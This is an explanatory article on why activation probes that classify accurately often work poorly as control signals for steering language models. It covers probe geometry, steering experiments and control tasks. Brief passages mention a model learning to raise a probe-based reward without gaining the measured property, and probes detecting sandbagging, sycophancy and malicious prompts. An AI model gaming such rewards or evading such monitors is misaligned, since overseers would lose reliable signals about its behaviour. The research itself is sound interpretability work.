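# Why activation probes that classify accurately can still fail as control signals

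## What is an activation probe, and how can its output be fed back to a model?

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is positive, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes that text. Researchers built probes to find out what information a model's internals hold, and many now hope to use them for control too. If a probe can detect that a model is about to produce a falsehood, its output might help prevent the falsehood. Engineers would feed that output back as a control signal to change what the model generates, but accurate probes often make poor control signals.

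### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

Within a round, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In Gemma 2-2B, the small Google model that Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied, the vector has 2,304 entries and the stack has 26 layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication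 channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. Its value for one token after one layer is a hidden state, or activation:

h = token embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of the current layer

A token's embedding is the vector it starts with. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's hidden state and a stored vector for each item in the vocabulary. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives every candidate token a raw score. Another function turns these scores into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an account of randomness in AI agents, describes the comparison between the hidden state and the stored vectors in detail.

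Information in the residual stream persists until a later layer deletes it, and different layers can use different parts of the space. Elhage and colleagues also found that the vectors that bring tokens into the model and those that score candidates for the next token mostly involve a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. So a hidden state has room for a lot of information that has little bearing on the next token, and a probe has access to all of it.

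### How researchers train a linear probe

Most probes are linear. They compute a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single number. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Take a toy hidden state with two entries, h = (2, −1), and a probe with w = (0.5, 1.5) and b = 0.2. The score is 1 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the probability is about 43%. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, the probe direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

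To find w and b, researchers run the model on labelled texts and store the hidden states from a chosen layer and token. They then adjust w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, using a loss that penalizes confident mistakes most. The language model's own weights don't change. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would fill in a parameter correctly when it called an outside program. They took the hidden state just before the model produced the value, labelled it 1 if the value then matched a reference answer and 0 if not, and fitted one probe for each layer. The best probe used a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model.

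A probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit its training examples by accident. Researchers therefore test it on examples held out of training. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yu and colleagues' probe reached 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the probability the model gave to its tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report 0.96 to 0.98 for their best probes of truthfulness and sentiment in three models.

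Figures like these describe offline accuracy, which is how well a probe classifies stored examples when nothing acts on its output. AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores rank the examples, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. But a controller that acts above a fixed threshold would then act too often.

### Four ways to act on a probe

**Adding a direction to the hidden state.** This is the usual form of steering. During generation, engineers replace h with

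h' = h + αv

at one or more layers, where v is a direction and α sets the strength, and the later layers compute from the altered vector. The obvious choice for v is the probe direction w. A little algebra shows what that achieves: the new score is s + α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a large enough α produces any score one likes. In the toy example, adding w once lifts the score from −0.3 to 2.2 and the probability from 43% to 90%.

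In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) fit a probe at each layer, set a permitted range for its output, and compute the smallest change to the hidden state that brings the output into that range. For a linear score that must rise from s to a bound c, the change is (c − s)w/‖w‖². If the score is already within the range, they add nothing. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the hidden state. Extending it to the text requires further assumptions, which Cheng and Amo Alonso call rigid.

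In **gating**, the probe's score determines whether to intervene, and the intervention itself can come from a separate mechanism. *GAPS* (2026), a paper on conditional steering, describes two earlier designs: one switches steering on when the hidden state aligns with a "condition" direction, and the other scales the steering by the output of a trained probe. The direction a gate reads doesn't have to influence the model's behavior, but the gate must be right at its threshold while the system can still act.

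Guided decoding uses the probe's score to select or reweight tokens or whole texts, without changing the hidden states. Yu and colleagues sample several versions of a call. In the simplest variant, they average the probe's probabilities over each version's parameters and submit the version with the highest average. Reranking by the probe raised the share of exactly correct calls by 4.6 percentage points on the two benchmarks with the most deeply nested parameters.

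However, a probe's success at selecting answers may reflect only their surface features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test with four sampled answers per question. On the 39 held-out questions where the four included both right and wrong answers, a probe picked a right one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, did so 35 times.

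A probe's score can serve as a cheap reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and training adjusts its weights to make high-reward text more likely. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 500 labelled responses, which cost under three dollars to label, were enough to build a reward probe. However, the model may learn to raise the score without acquiring the property the probe is meant to measure.

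Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, guarded against this by computing rewards from the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model. Their system uses probes to reduce false claims by Google's Gemma 3 12B. One probe flags suspect claims, and others reward the model for retracting or correcting them. The reward probes also pick the best of 32 attempts at a correction. False claims fell by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the retrained model's own writing and 35 from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

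### How probe directions came to serve for steering

The practice of using probe results to steer models took shape in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens, using 5,918 question-answer pairs, four-fifths for training and one-fifth for validation. The best probe classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. During generation, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in a "truthful" direction at every token.

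Li and colleagues compared several such directions on a score that multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by declining to comment. Without intervention the model scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the probe direction 34.8%, and the mean-difference direction, which runs from the average hidden state of false answers to that of true ones, 42.3%. The probe direction was therefore weaker than the mean-difference direction even in the work that made the idea popular. The probes were still useful for choosing where to intervene. When they shifted all the heads instead of only those the probes selected, the score fell from 42.3% to 35.4%.

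A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider programme in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into "reading" and "control". They extracted a reading vector for a concept such as honesty, typically as the main axis of difference between paired hidden states, and then added it to the model's activations or projected it out. They also warned that what works for reading may not work for control. They argued that predictive accuracy establishes only a correlation, that showing a cause requires stimulating or suppressing the activity and observing a change in behaviour, and that showing the model needs the activity requires removing it. They found that their fixed reading vector, which pushes every input in the same direction, controlled the model less effectively than a vector computed separately for each input.

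In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 500 concepts and used each probe's weight vector both to detect its concept and to steer a model toward it. The probes detected the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but steering with the same vectors scored an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on the same scale.

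### Offline accuracy and control are different questions

Offline accuracy measures how well a score predicts a label on hidden states that the model produced without intervention. A score works for control if acting on it changes the output as intended, while working on hidden states that the action has altered. Even guided decoding alters them indirectly, since a chosen token becomes part of the context for everything after it.

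A probe can classify accurately at a layer where editing the hidden states fails to control the output. In *Decodability Is Not Controllability*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a text-to-speech system that imitates the voice in a reference recording. At a late layer, a probe identified the speaker with 97.0% accuracy, but when they edited the hidden states there to change one speaker's voice into another's, the target voice did not dominate in any of 60 pairings. Edits made early in the network succeeded in all 60.

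The gap also appears when a probe only has to flag errors. Prasad and colleagues' probe for flagging false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on stored examples. In live use, it ran on the retrained model's hidden states and on stretches of text marked out by another probe. 85% of the claims it flagged there were false, but it caught only 56% of all false claims. AUROC and catch rate measure different things, so these figures don't by themselves show that the probe became less accurate. But the false claims it misses go uncorrected, even if its AUROC is high.

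Adding w to a hidden state always raises the probe's reading, regardless of how it affects the text. Similarly, heating an accurate thermometer raises its reading without warming the room.

The comparison fails because a thermometer is separate from the heating system, whereas a probe direction lies in the same vector that the later layers use for their computation. Some directions can both classify the output and change it. Galeone and colleagues found one for output format. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma 2-2B always wrapped it in the markers that display text as code. A single direction, taken from the model's output weights, separated wrapped from unwrapped output, and adding it with enough strength removed the markers every time; none of 100 random directions did so. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found the same for output language. In one small model, a push along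 the axis that separates English from Chinese produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal size.

However, Galeone and colleagues could separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with an AUROC of 1.000 in the same Gemma model. Steering along the mean-difference direction, itself a perfect detector, made the model fabricate more answers. Perfect detection therefore did not show whether steering would succeed or fail. A better guide may be how well the model's own output machinery can decode the concept from the hidden state. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that this measure correlated with the strength of the steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models, across 24 families of simple binary concepts. Steering had no effect where a concept was present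 but not aligned with the output.

Several distinct causes can separate a good detector from a good control signal:

- The direction that best separates two classes depends on how hidden states vary within each class (their covariance), and it can point well away from the direction that changes behaviour.
- A hidden state can hold information that the model does not use when it produces the behaviour in question.
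- An intervention moves hidden states away from the ones on which the probe learned, and the score may lose its meaning there.
- A probe that learned from text by people or by another model (off-policy data) may meet rather different hidden states when the model generates its own (on-policy data).
- A score can correctly flag an output as bad and still be no guide to whether intervening would make it better.

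## Why is the best direction for detecting a concept not the best one for changing it?

Researchers can use the same labelled hidden states to compute one direction for detecting a concept and another for changing it. The two directions usually differ because hidden states vary for many reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Two directions from the same examples

The mean difference is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states with and without the concept. It doesn't depend on how widely the examples scatter around their averages. If they scatter widely along Δμ, the two groups overlap in that direction and Δμ is a poor detector.

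The Fisher discriminant, which takes its name from the statistician Ronald Fisher, does take the scatter into account. It is the direction w that maximizes

(w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the squared gap between the two groups' average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a group. Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies within a group and how closely the coordinates vary together. At the maximum, Σw is proportional to Δμ, so

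w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If both groups have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance Σ, no score reaches a higher AUROC than the discriminant. The discriminant and the mean difference point in the same direction if the scatter is equal in every direction.

Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates, with

Δμ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 1.9], [1.9, 1]]

The groups' means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each group, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2, as large as the gap, so the mean difference separates the groups rather poorly, with an AUROC of 0.76. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the concept. But its correlation with the first is 0.95, so it tracks the noise there almost perfectly, and the discriminant uses it to subtract that noise. Inverting Σ gives a direction proportional to (1, −1.9), so the score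 is x₁ − 1.9x₂. The gap between the groups' average scores is still 2, but the standard deviation falls to 0.62 and the AUROC rises to 0.99.

The same direction works much less well as a push. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.47, −0.88). Adding it moves the first coordinate by only 0.47, and 78% of its squared length goes into the second coordinate, on which the classes do not differ. The probe's score doesn't show this problem. A push of length 0.93 along the discriminant raises the score by 2, the whole gap between the classes, but moves the first coordinate only 22% of the distance between them.

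### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example with two channels. The first picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier weights both channels equally strongly (1 and −1), even though only the first contains the signal. In another example, the channel without the signal has twice the weight of the channel with it. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

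Haufe and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, while a pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single signal, the pattern a follows from the filter w:

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance of the data. In the two-coordinate example, multiplying Σ by (1, −1.9) gives (0.39, 0), which points along the mean difference. (Σₓ also includes the variation between the groups, but here that affects only the length of the result.) So the discriminant is the filter and the mean difference is the pattern. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because the raw weights often fall on sources that merely help to cancel correlated noise.

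The pattern is a natural candidate for steering a language model because it is how hidden states with the concept differ from those without it. But Haufe and colleagues were only interpreting recordings, whereas the effect of a push also depends on what the model's later layers compute. If the output depends on x₁, the first coordinate in the example, a push along the mean difference works more than twice as well as an equally long push along the discriminant. If the later layers instead cancel noise by computing x₁ − 1.9x₂ themselves, a unit push along the discriminant changes that quantity by 2.15, compared with 1 for the mean difference, so the discriminant works better. Covariance alone doesn't determine which case holds, so someone has to steer real models and measure the effect.

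### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker did this for a whole range of directions between the two. They used three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way up, and computed

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the covariance counts. With a small λ, the direction leans toward the discriminant. As λ grows, it turns toward the mean difference. The extra term is also a practical necessity, since Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. They tried 13 values of λ, from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate, and then Δμ itself.

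The truthfulness test used the 5,882 reference answers in TruthfulQA, true and false, and the sentiment test used 2,000 Yelp reviews. The directions were computed on half of each set and tested on the other half. Detection was measured by AUROC on the held-out half. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt was the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds that the next word would be one of eight positive words rather than one of eight negative ones.

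A strong push changes a lot besides its target, so a direction could look effective merely because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They then compared the steering effects of all directions at strengths where this change was equal and small, about 0.001 to 0.003 nats (the unit for KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms).

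In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best at much larger λ, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. In LLaMA, the mean difference shifted the margin between the true answer and its strongest rival by 0.33 nats, which makes the true answer about 39% more likely relative to that rival. The best detector shifted it by 0.07 nats, or about 7%.

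A direction can work for control even when it is nearly useless for detection. The oddest example is Gemma, whose mean difference hardly separates true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.60) but steers truthfulness almost as strongly as Qwen's.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the covariance explanation. They assumed that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, so a direction's effect should be proportional to its cosine with Δμ times the largest push the side-effect budget allows. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the cosine is low, and the predicted effect is 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. The prediction put the steering optimum in the right region in all six cases and had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured curves, but a high correlation is easy to get when both curves climb from near zero. The sizes fit less well, with a prediction of 38% against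 a measured 21% for LLaMA, and 33% against 64% for Gemma. Still, the later layers in LLaMA and Qwen do not seem to apply the probe's own filter for truthfulness, because the best detector would steer more strongly if they did.

### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, producing 99% to 111% of its effect. Directions somewhat further along steered better. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best one on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where it had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

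Much of this exception came from a difference between the texts used for probing and for steering. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompts contained only 24 words of the review plus the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the experiment with matched texts. They computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts, and for truthfulness they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts. The table gives steering effects as a percentage of the mean difference's effect in the same setting. The "chosen" direction is the one that steered best on the first half of the test data.

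| Concept and model | Best AUROC, original texts | λ = τ, original | λ = τ, matched | Chosen, original | Chosen, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 21% | 29% | 101% | 104% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% | 110% | 108% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% | 107% | 187% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 76% | 22% | 131% | 103% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% | 156% | 131% |
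| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% | 127% | 99% |

With matched texts, sentiment looks more like truthfulness. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. The 22% for LLaMA makes the gap look slightly larger than it is, because LLaMA's best detector moved to 32τ, closer to where steering works best.

The result for truthfulness in Gemma was the opposite. Without the instruction, the mean difference lost about two-thirds of its effect, and the direction at λ = τ now steered better. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was, but only slightly. So the mean difference doesn't always steer better than a good probe. The more robust finding is that detection peaks before steering as one moves from the discriminant toward the mean difference.

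That ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations when Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model. They compared the set of directions that detected within one standard error of the best with the set that steered within one standard error of the best. The ordering counted as holding if the steering set lay further toward Δμ, even if the two sets overlapped, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not overlap. The one failure was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer in the intended direction. The ordering also held in the four cases where rotating the hidden state toward a direction, instead of adding the direction to it, could produce the same side effect.

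The choice of layer mattered far more for steering than for detection. In LLaMA, the best AUROC for truthfulness was 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering with the mean difference changed the answer by 0.33 nats at layer 14 but only 0.01 at layer 28, even though it disturbed neutral text more at layer 28. A high AUROC at a late layer is therefore a poor reason to steer there.

These results concern directions computed from a formula. A probe trained by logistic regression on a few thousand examples can end up with a different direction, especially if the penalty on large weights is light. The finding probably extends to trained probes, since Li and colleagues used them on LLaMA-7B and the mean difference also beat the probe direction there, but the percentages may differ. Sadeghi and Becker studied one direction at a time, and several directions together might behave differently.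 The split was also weaker for the third of their three concepts, whether the model lacks an answer to a question. Finally, they measured shifts in likelihood, which may not change the answer the model gives.

### Other models and behaviours

A similar difference between detection and control appears in a much larger model. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) examines whether a 70-billion-parameter model calls an external tool while it works on a problem. A linear probe could detect the type of heading under which the model writes its next step. But on held-out mathematics problems, steering with the mean-difference vector suppressed tool use far more strongly than steering with the probe direction.

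*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compares directions for human values in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes detected whether a text involved a value with an average F1 score of 0.78 (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are right with the share of relevant texts that the probe finds). In all 12 pairs, the cosine between the probe's direction and the direction that steered the model was between 0.01 and 0.09. Two random vectors in a space of that size have an average absolute cosine of 0.012, and 95% of random pairs fall below 0.031, so the largest of the 12 cosines are small but still larger than most random pairs would produce.

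However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of geometry. The probes separated texts that involve a value from texts that don't, while the steering directions captured how the model's state shifts when it writes text that emphasizes the value. One would expect these contrasts to give different directions even without any noise to cancel. Sadeghi and Becker computed both directions from the same examples and found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 at the probe end of their range, which is probably a better estimate of the effect of covariance alone.

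Other evidence links detection with steering. Across 36 datasets of model behaviours, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering along the mean difference had larger effects, and moved fewer examples the wrong way, when the two groups of hidden states separated clearly along that direction. The best directions for detection and steering can still differ, because this result concerns separation along the steering direction, and the best probe may separate the groups along another. Gemma's mean difference is also an exception to the correlation, since it steered truthfulness while barely separating the answers.

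*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of using one direction for both detection and steering. It reports that directions useful for detection can also steer, and calls this perhaps the most surprising property of the concepts it studied. But it also illustrates a case in which two classes are linearly separable and a single shift turns one into the other, yet the classes overlap along the direction of the shift. In that case, one cannot recover the steering direction from the detector.

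### When concepts share directions

Besides noise, the gap can arise because a model stores many concepts in the same space and their directions overlap. Suppose the later layers read two concepts from a hidden state, one with the vector r₁ = (1, 0) and the other with r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding r₁ raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r₂, raises the first reading by 0.8 and doesn't change the second. So the vector that reads a concept differs from the one that changes it with the least effect on other concepts, unless the reading vectors are all perpendicular to one another.

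Suppose the model writes two concepts into the hidden state along overlapping vectors v₁ and v₂. Adding v₁ then changes only the first concept, but a vector that reads the first concept without also picking up the second must be at right angles to v₂, so it must differ in direction from v₁. Whether we start from the reading vectors or the writing vectors, the condition is the same: the vector that writes one concept must be at right angles to the vectors that read the others. No set of vectors can meet this condition exactly when there are more concepts than dimensions.

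*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) formalizes this distinction for the last step of a language model, where the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with each vocabulary vector. It defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". The difference between the two words' vocabulary vectors gives a reading vector, whose dot product with the hidden state determines the log-odds of "queen" over "king". A writing vector is a change in the hidden state that shifts those odds without changing any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French.

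To get from one to the other, Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a causal inner product, under which independent concepts are at right angles. They argue that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this assumption they derive a family of suitable inner products, and from that family they pick the simplest. The conversion is then

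writing vector = C⁻¹ × reading vector

where C is the covariance of the vocabulary vectors. After a change of coordinates that makes C the identity matrix, the reading and writing vectors are the same. In this sense a concept has one direction after all, and the two versions differ only because ordinary coordinates are the wrong ones.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Reading vectors built from pairs of words could distinguish French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male–female vector could not. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male–female writing vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. On similar prompts, adding this vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the odds of capitalized "King".

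The theory's vectors have an important advantage over ordinary probes because they are built from matched word pairs. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French would also learn to respond to men, but one of these vectors would not. Park and colleagues took it as a good sign that unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles under their inner product. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work and of a related paper on categories and hierarchies, reports that this orthogonality turns up practically everywhere, even where it should not, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The interventions on next words are better evidence because they could have failed.

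A single conversion for all contexts may also be too simple. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a probe vector to a hidden state as a "type mismatch". A probe vector is a rule for turning hidden states into scores, and we can treat such a rule as a displacement only in a flat, Euclidean space. The mean difference avoids this problem because subtracting one hidden state from another gives a displacement.

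Their alternative, dual steering, averages the vocabulary vectors, weighting each by the probability the model gives its token. It adds the probe vector to this average, then finds the hidden state that would produce the new average. They prove that, of all the hidden states that reach a given probe score, this one changes the model's prediction least in KL divergence. If the prediction also separates into the target concept and everything else, this state changes everything else least. For a small push, the method amounts to multiplying the probe vector by the inverse covariance of the vocabulary vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Weighting all tokens equally would give the conversion from the causal inner product, but the model's probabilities vary with context, so the right push does too.

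In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from a verb's base form to its third-person form, in a sentence that ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe vector directly shifted a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" during steering. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". However, dual steering takes the probe as given, so if the probe responds to something that merely accompanies the concept, the method will efficiently change that instead.

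This theory explains why intermediate directions might beat the mean difference at an equal side effect in Sadeghi and Becker's measurements. The mean difference can contain components that disturb unrelated text without helping to change the target, and Gemma's seems to contain a large one. But the gain for sentiment mostly vanished with matched texts, so there is little evidence that this matters much in practice. The theory also covers only the step from the last hidden state to the next token. Sadeghi and Becker steered in the middle of the network, many layers earlier, and nobody has shown that the vocabulary's covariance gives the right conversion there.

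In those middle layers, one concept may even have several vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the gap between the best vectors for the two jobs a "predict/control discrepancy" and sketch how attention, which copies information between tokens, could produce it. Suppose a layer adds to each token's hidden state a transformed copy of the previous token's:

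new state = t + A × (previous token's state)

If v marks toxic content in the current token, then Av marks toxic content in the token before it. Researchers who train a probe on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, may find Av, which predicts toxic text well. But subtracting Av from every token removes only the signal that the previous token was toxic, and the next word may depend more on v. An effective intervention would probably subtract some of both, in proportions that researchers could find only by experiment. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as speculation, and it is still a hypothesis about real models.

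### Carrying directions from one model to another

If a probe vector and a push really are different kinds of object, they should need different treatment when one moves them to another model. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with their three models. They fitted linear maps between the models' hidden states on 12,800 neutral texts, without using any labels for the concepts:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

A push δ in model A becomes Mδ in model B, because subtracting two states cancels the constant b. To apply A's probe w to B's hidden states, however, one first translates those states back into A's space with a map N. The score w·(N h_B) equals (Nᵀw)·h_B, so the probe's vector in model B is Nᵀw.

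When each type of direction was transferred between models by its own method, the probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance AUROC across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts. The mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

Transferring a direction between models with the wrong rule could make it nearly useless. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred Gemma's mean difference to the other two models using the rule for pushes, it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences. With the rule for probes, it had between −13% and 7%, which is essentially nothing. Probes transferred into Gemma with the rule for pushes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC, compared with 86% to 91% with the rule for probes. These results strongly support treating pushes and probes as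 different kinds of object, at least where Gemma is involved. The choice of rule mattered much less between LLaMA and Qwen.

The comparison between the two roles is less certain. Under criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, two showed good transfer of both roles, and only one showed good transfer of the probe with poor transfer of steering. AUROC also makes the probes look better than they are, because it changes little near its ceiling. On a scale that measures the distance between the two groups, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and they still outperformed steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts considerably less well than the neutral ones, so some of the lost steering effect may come from the maps rather than from any difference between the models.

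## How can a probe be accurate about something the model does not use?

Choosing a better direction helps only if the model uses the information that the probe detects. A probe can classify almost perfectly from information that plays no part in the behaviour, but steering with it will then do little. The probe may have learned a surface cue that correlates with the label, such as the length of an answer. It may detect real information about the label that later layers do not use. Or most of its weight may lie along directions in which hidden states hardly vary, and which therefore have almost no effect on the output.

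### Surface cues

Suppose a model's wrong answers tend to be unfinished sentences. Hidden states carry information about length and punctuation, so a probe for correctness can do well just by detecting unfinished sentences. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction might then make the answers longer but no more correct.

Researchers who probed models for grammar also worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model had computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and training the same kind of probe to predict it. No model computes these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized which word gets which. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on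 this control task. Popular probes of ELMo, a language model of the time, had low selectivity.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a control task on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe, a small neural network, predicted the answer to a simple task from the model's hidden state, and was counted as correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses. When the task was to name an object's colour, the probes scored 82% to 88%, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, so the high accuracy was not good evidence that the models had worked out the colour. There are so few common colour words that a probe can list the most frequent ones and ignore the object. Without the control, Nadaf would have recorded six false positives, one for each model.

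But control tasks don't detect every cue. If wrong answers are usually short, shuffling the labels breaks the link between length and label. A probe that depends on length then does badly on the control task, so its selectivity is misleadingly high. To find such a cue, researchers have to train a second classifier on features of the visible text and check whether the probe is more accurate.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested small models that had to write the conclusion of a logical argument. It compared probes on the models' hidden states with a baseline that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it was complete. When answers were labelled as correct by matching keywords, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 in transfer tests and the probes had 0.856. When two frontier language models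 judged the answers instead, the ten features reached 0.947 under a strict standard of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. Combining the features with the probes brought no improvement. The features worked well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are visible in the answer itself.

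The keyword labels marked 15.7% of answers correct, while the judges' strict standard marked 5.5% correct. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its surface form, so hidden states that record surface form will predict the label, even on new kinds of problem. Probing the model before it starts to answer removes the answer's surface features, but the probe can still use the question's. In transfer tests at this stage, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe.

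This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same ten features, but it does mean that their accuracy is not evidence of anything deeper. A more direct test is to remove the suspected cue. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports such a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

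*The Illusion of Intent* reports a much larger drop for probes that detect malicious prompts. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. This is far worse than guessing, because the probes now ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones almost every time. The edited prompts probably contained a misleading cue. If so, the drop exaggerates how much the probes had relied on the removed words.

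### Information that later layers ignore

A model can also compute something without using it, because nothing in the architecture forces later layers to read what an earlier layer added to the residual stream.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model needs a piece of information by deleting it. For a direction v of length 1, the deletion is

h' = h − (v·h)v

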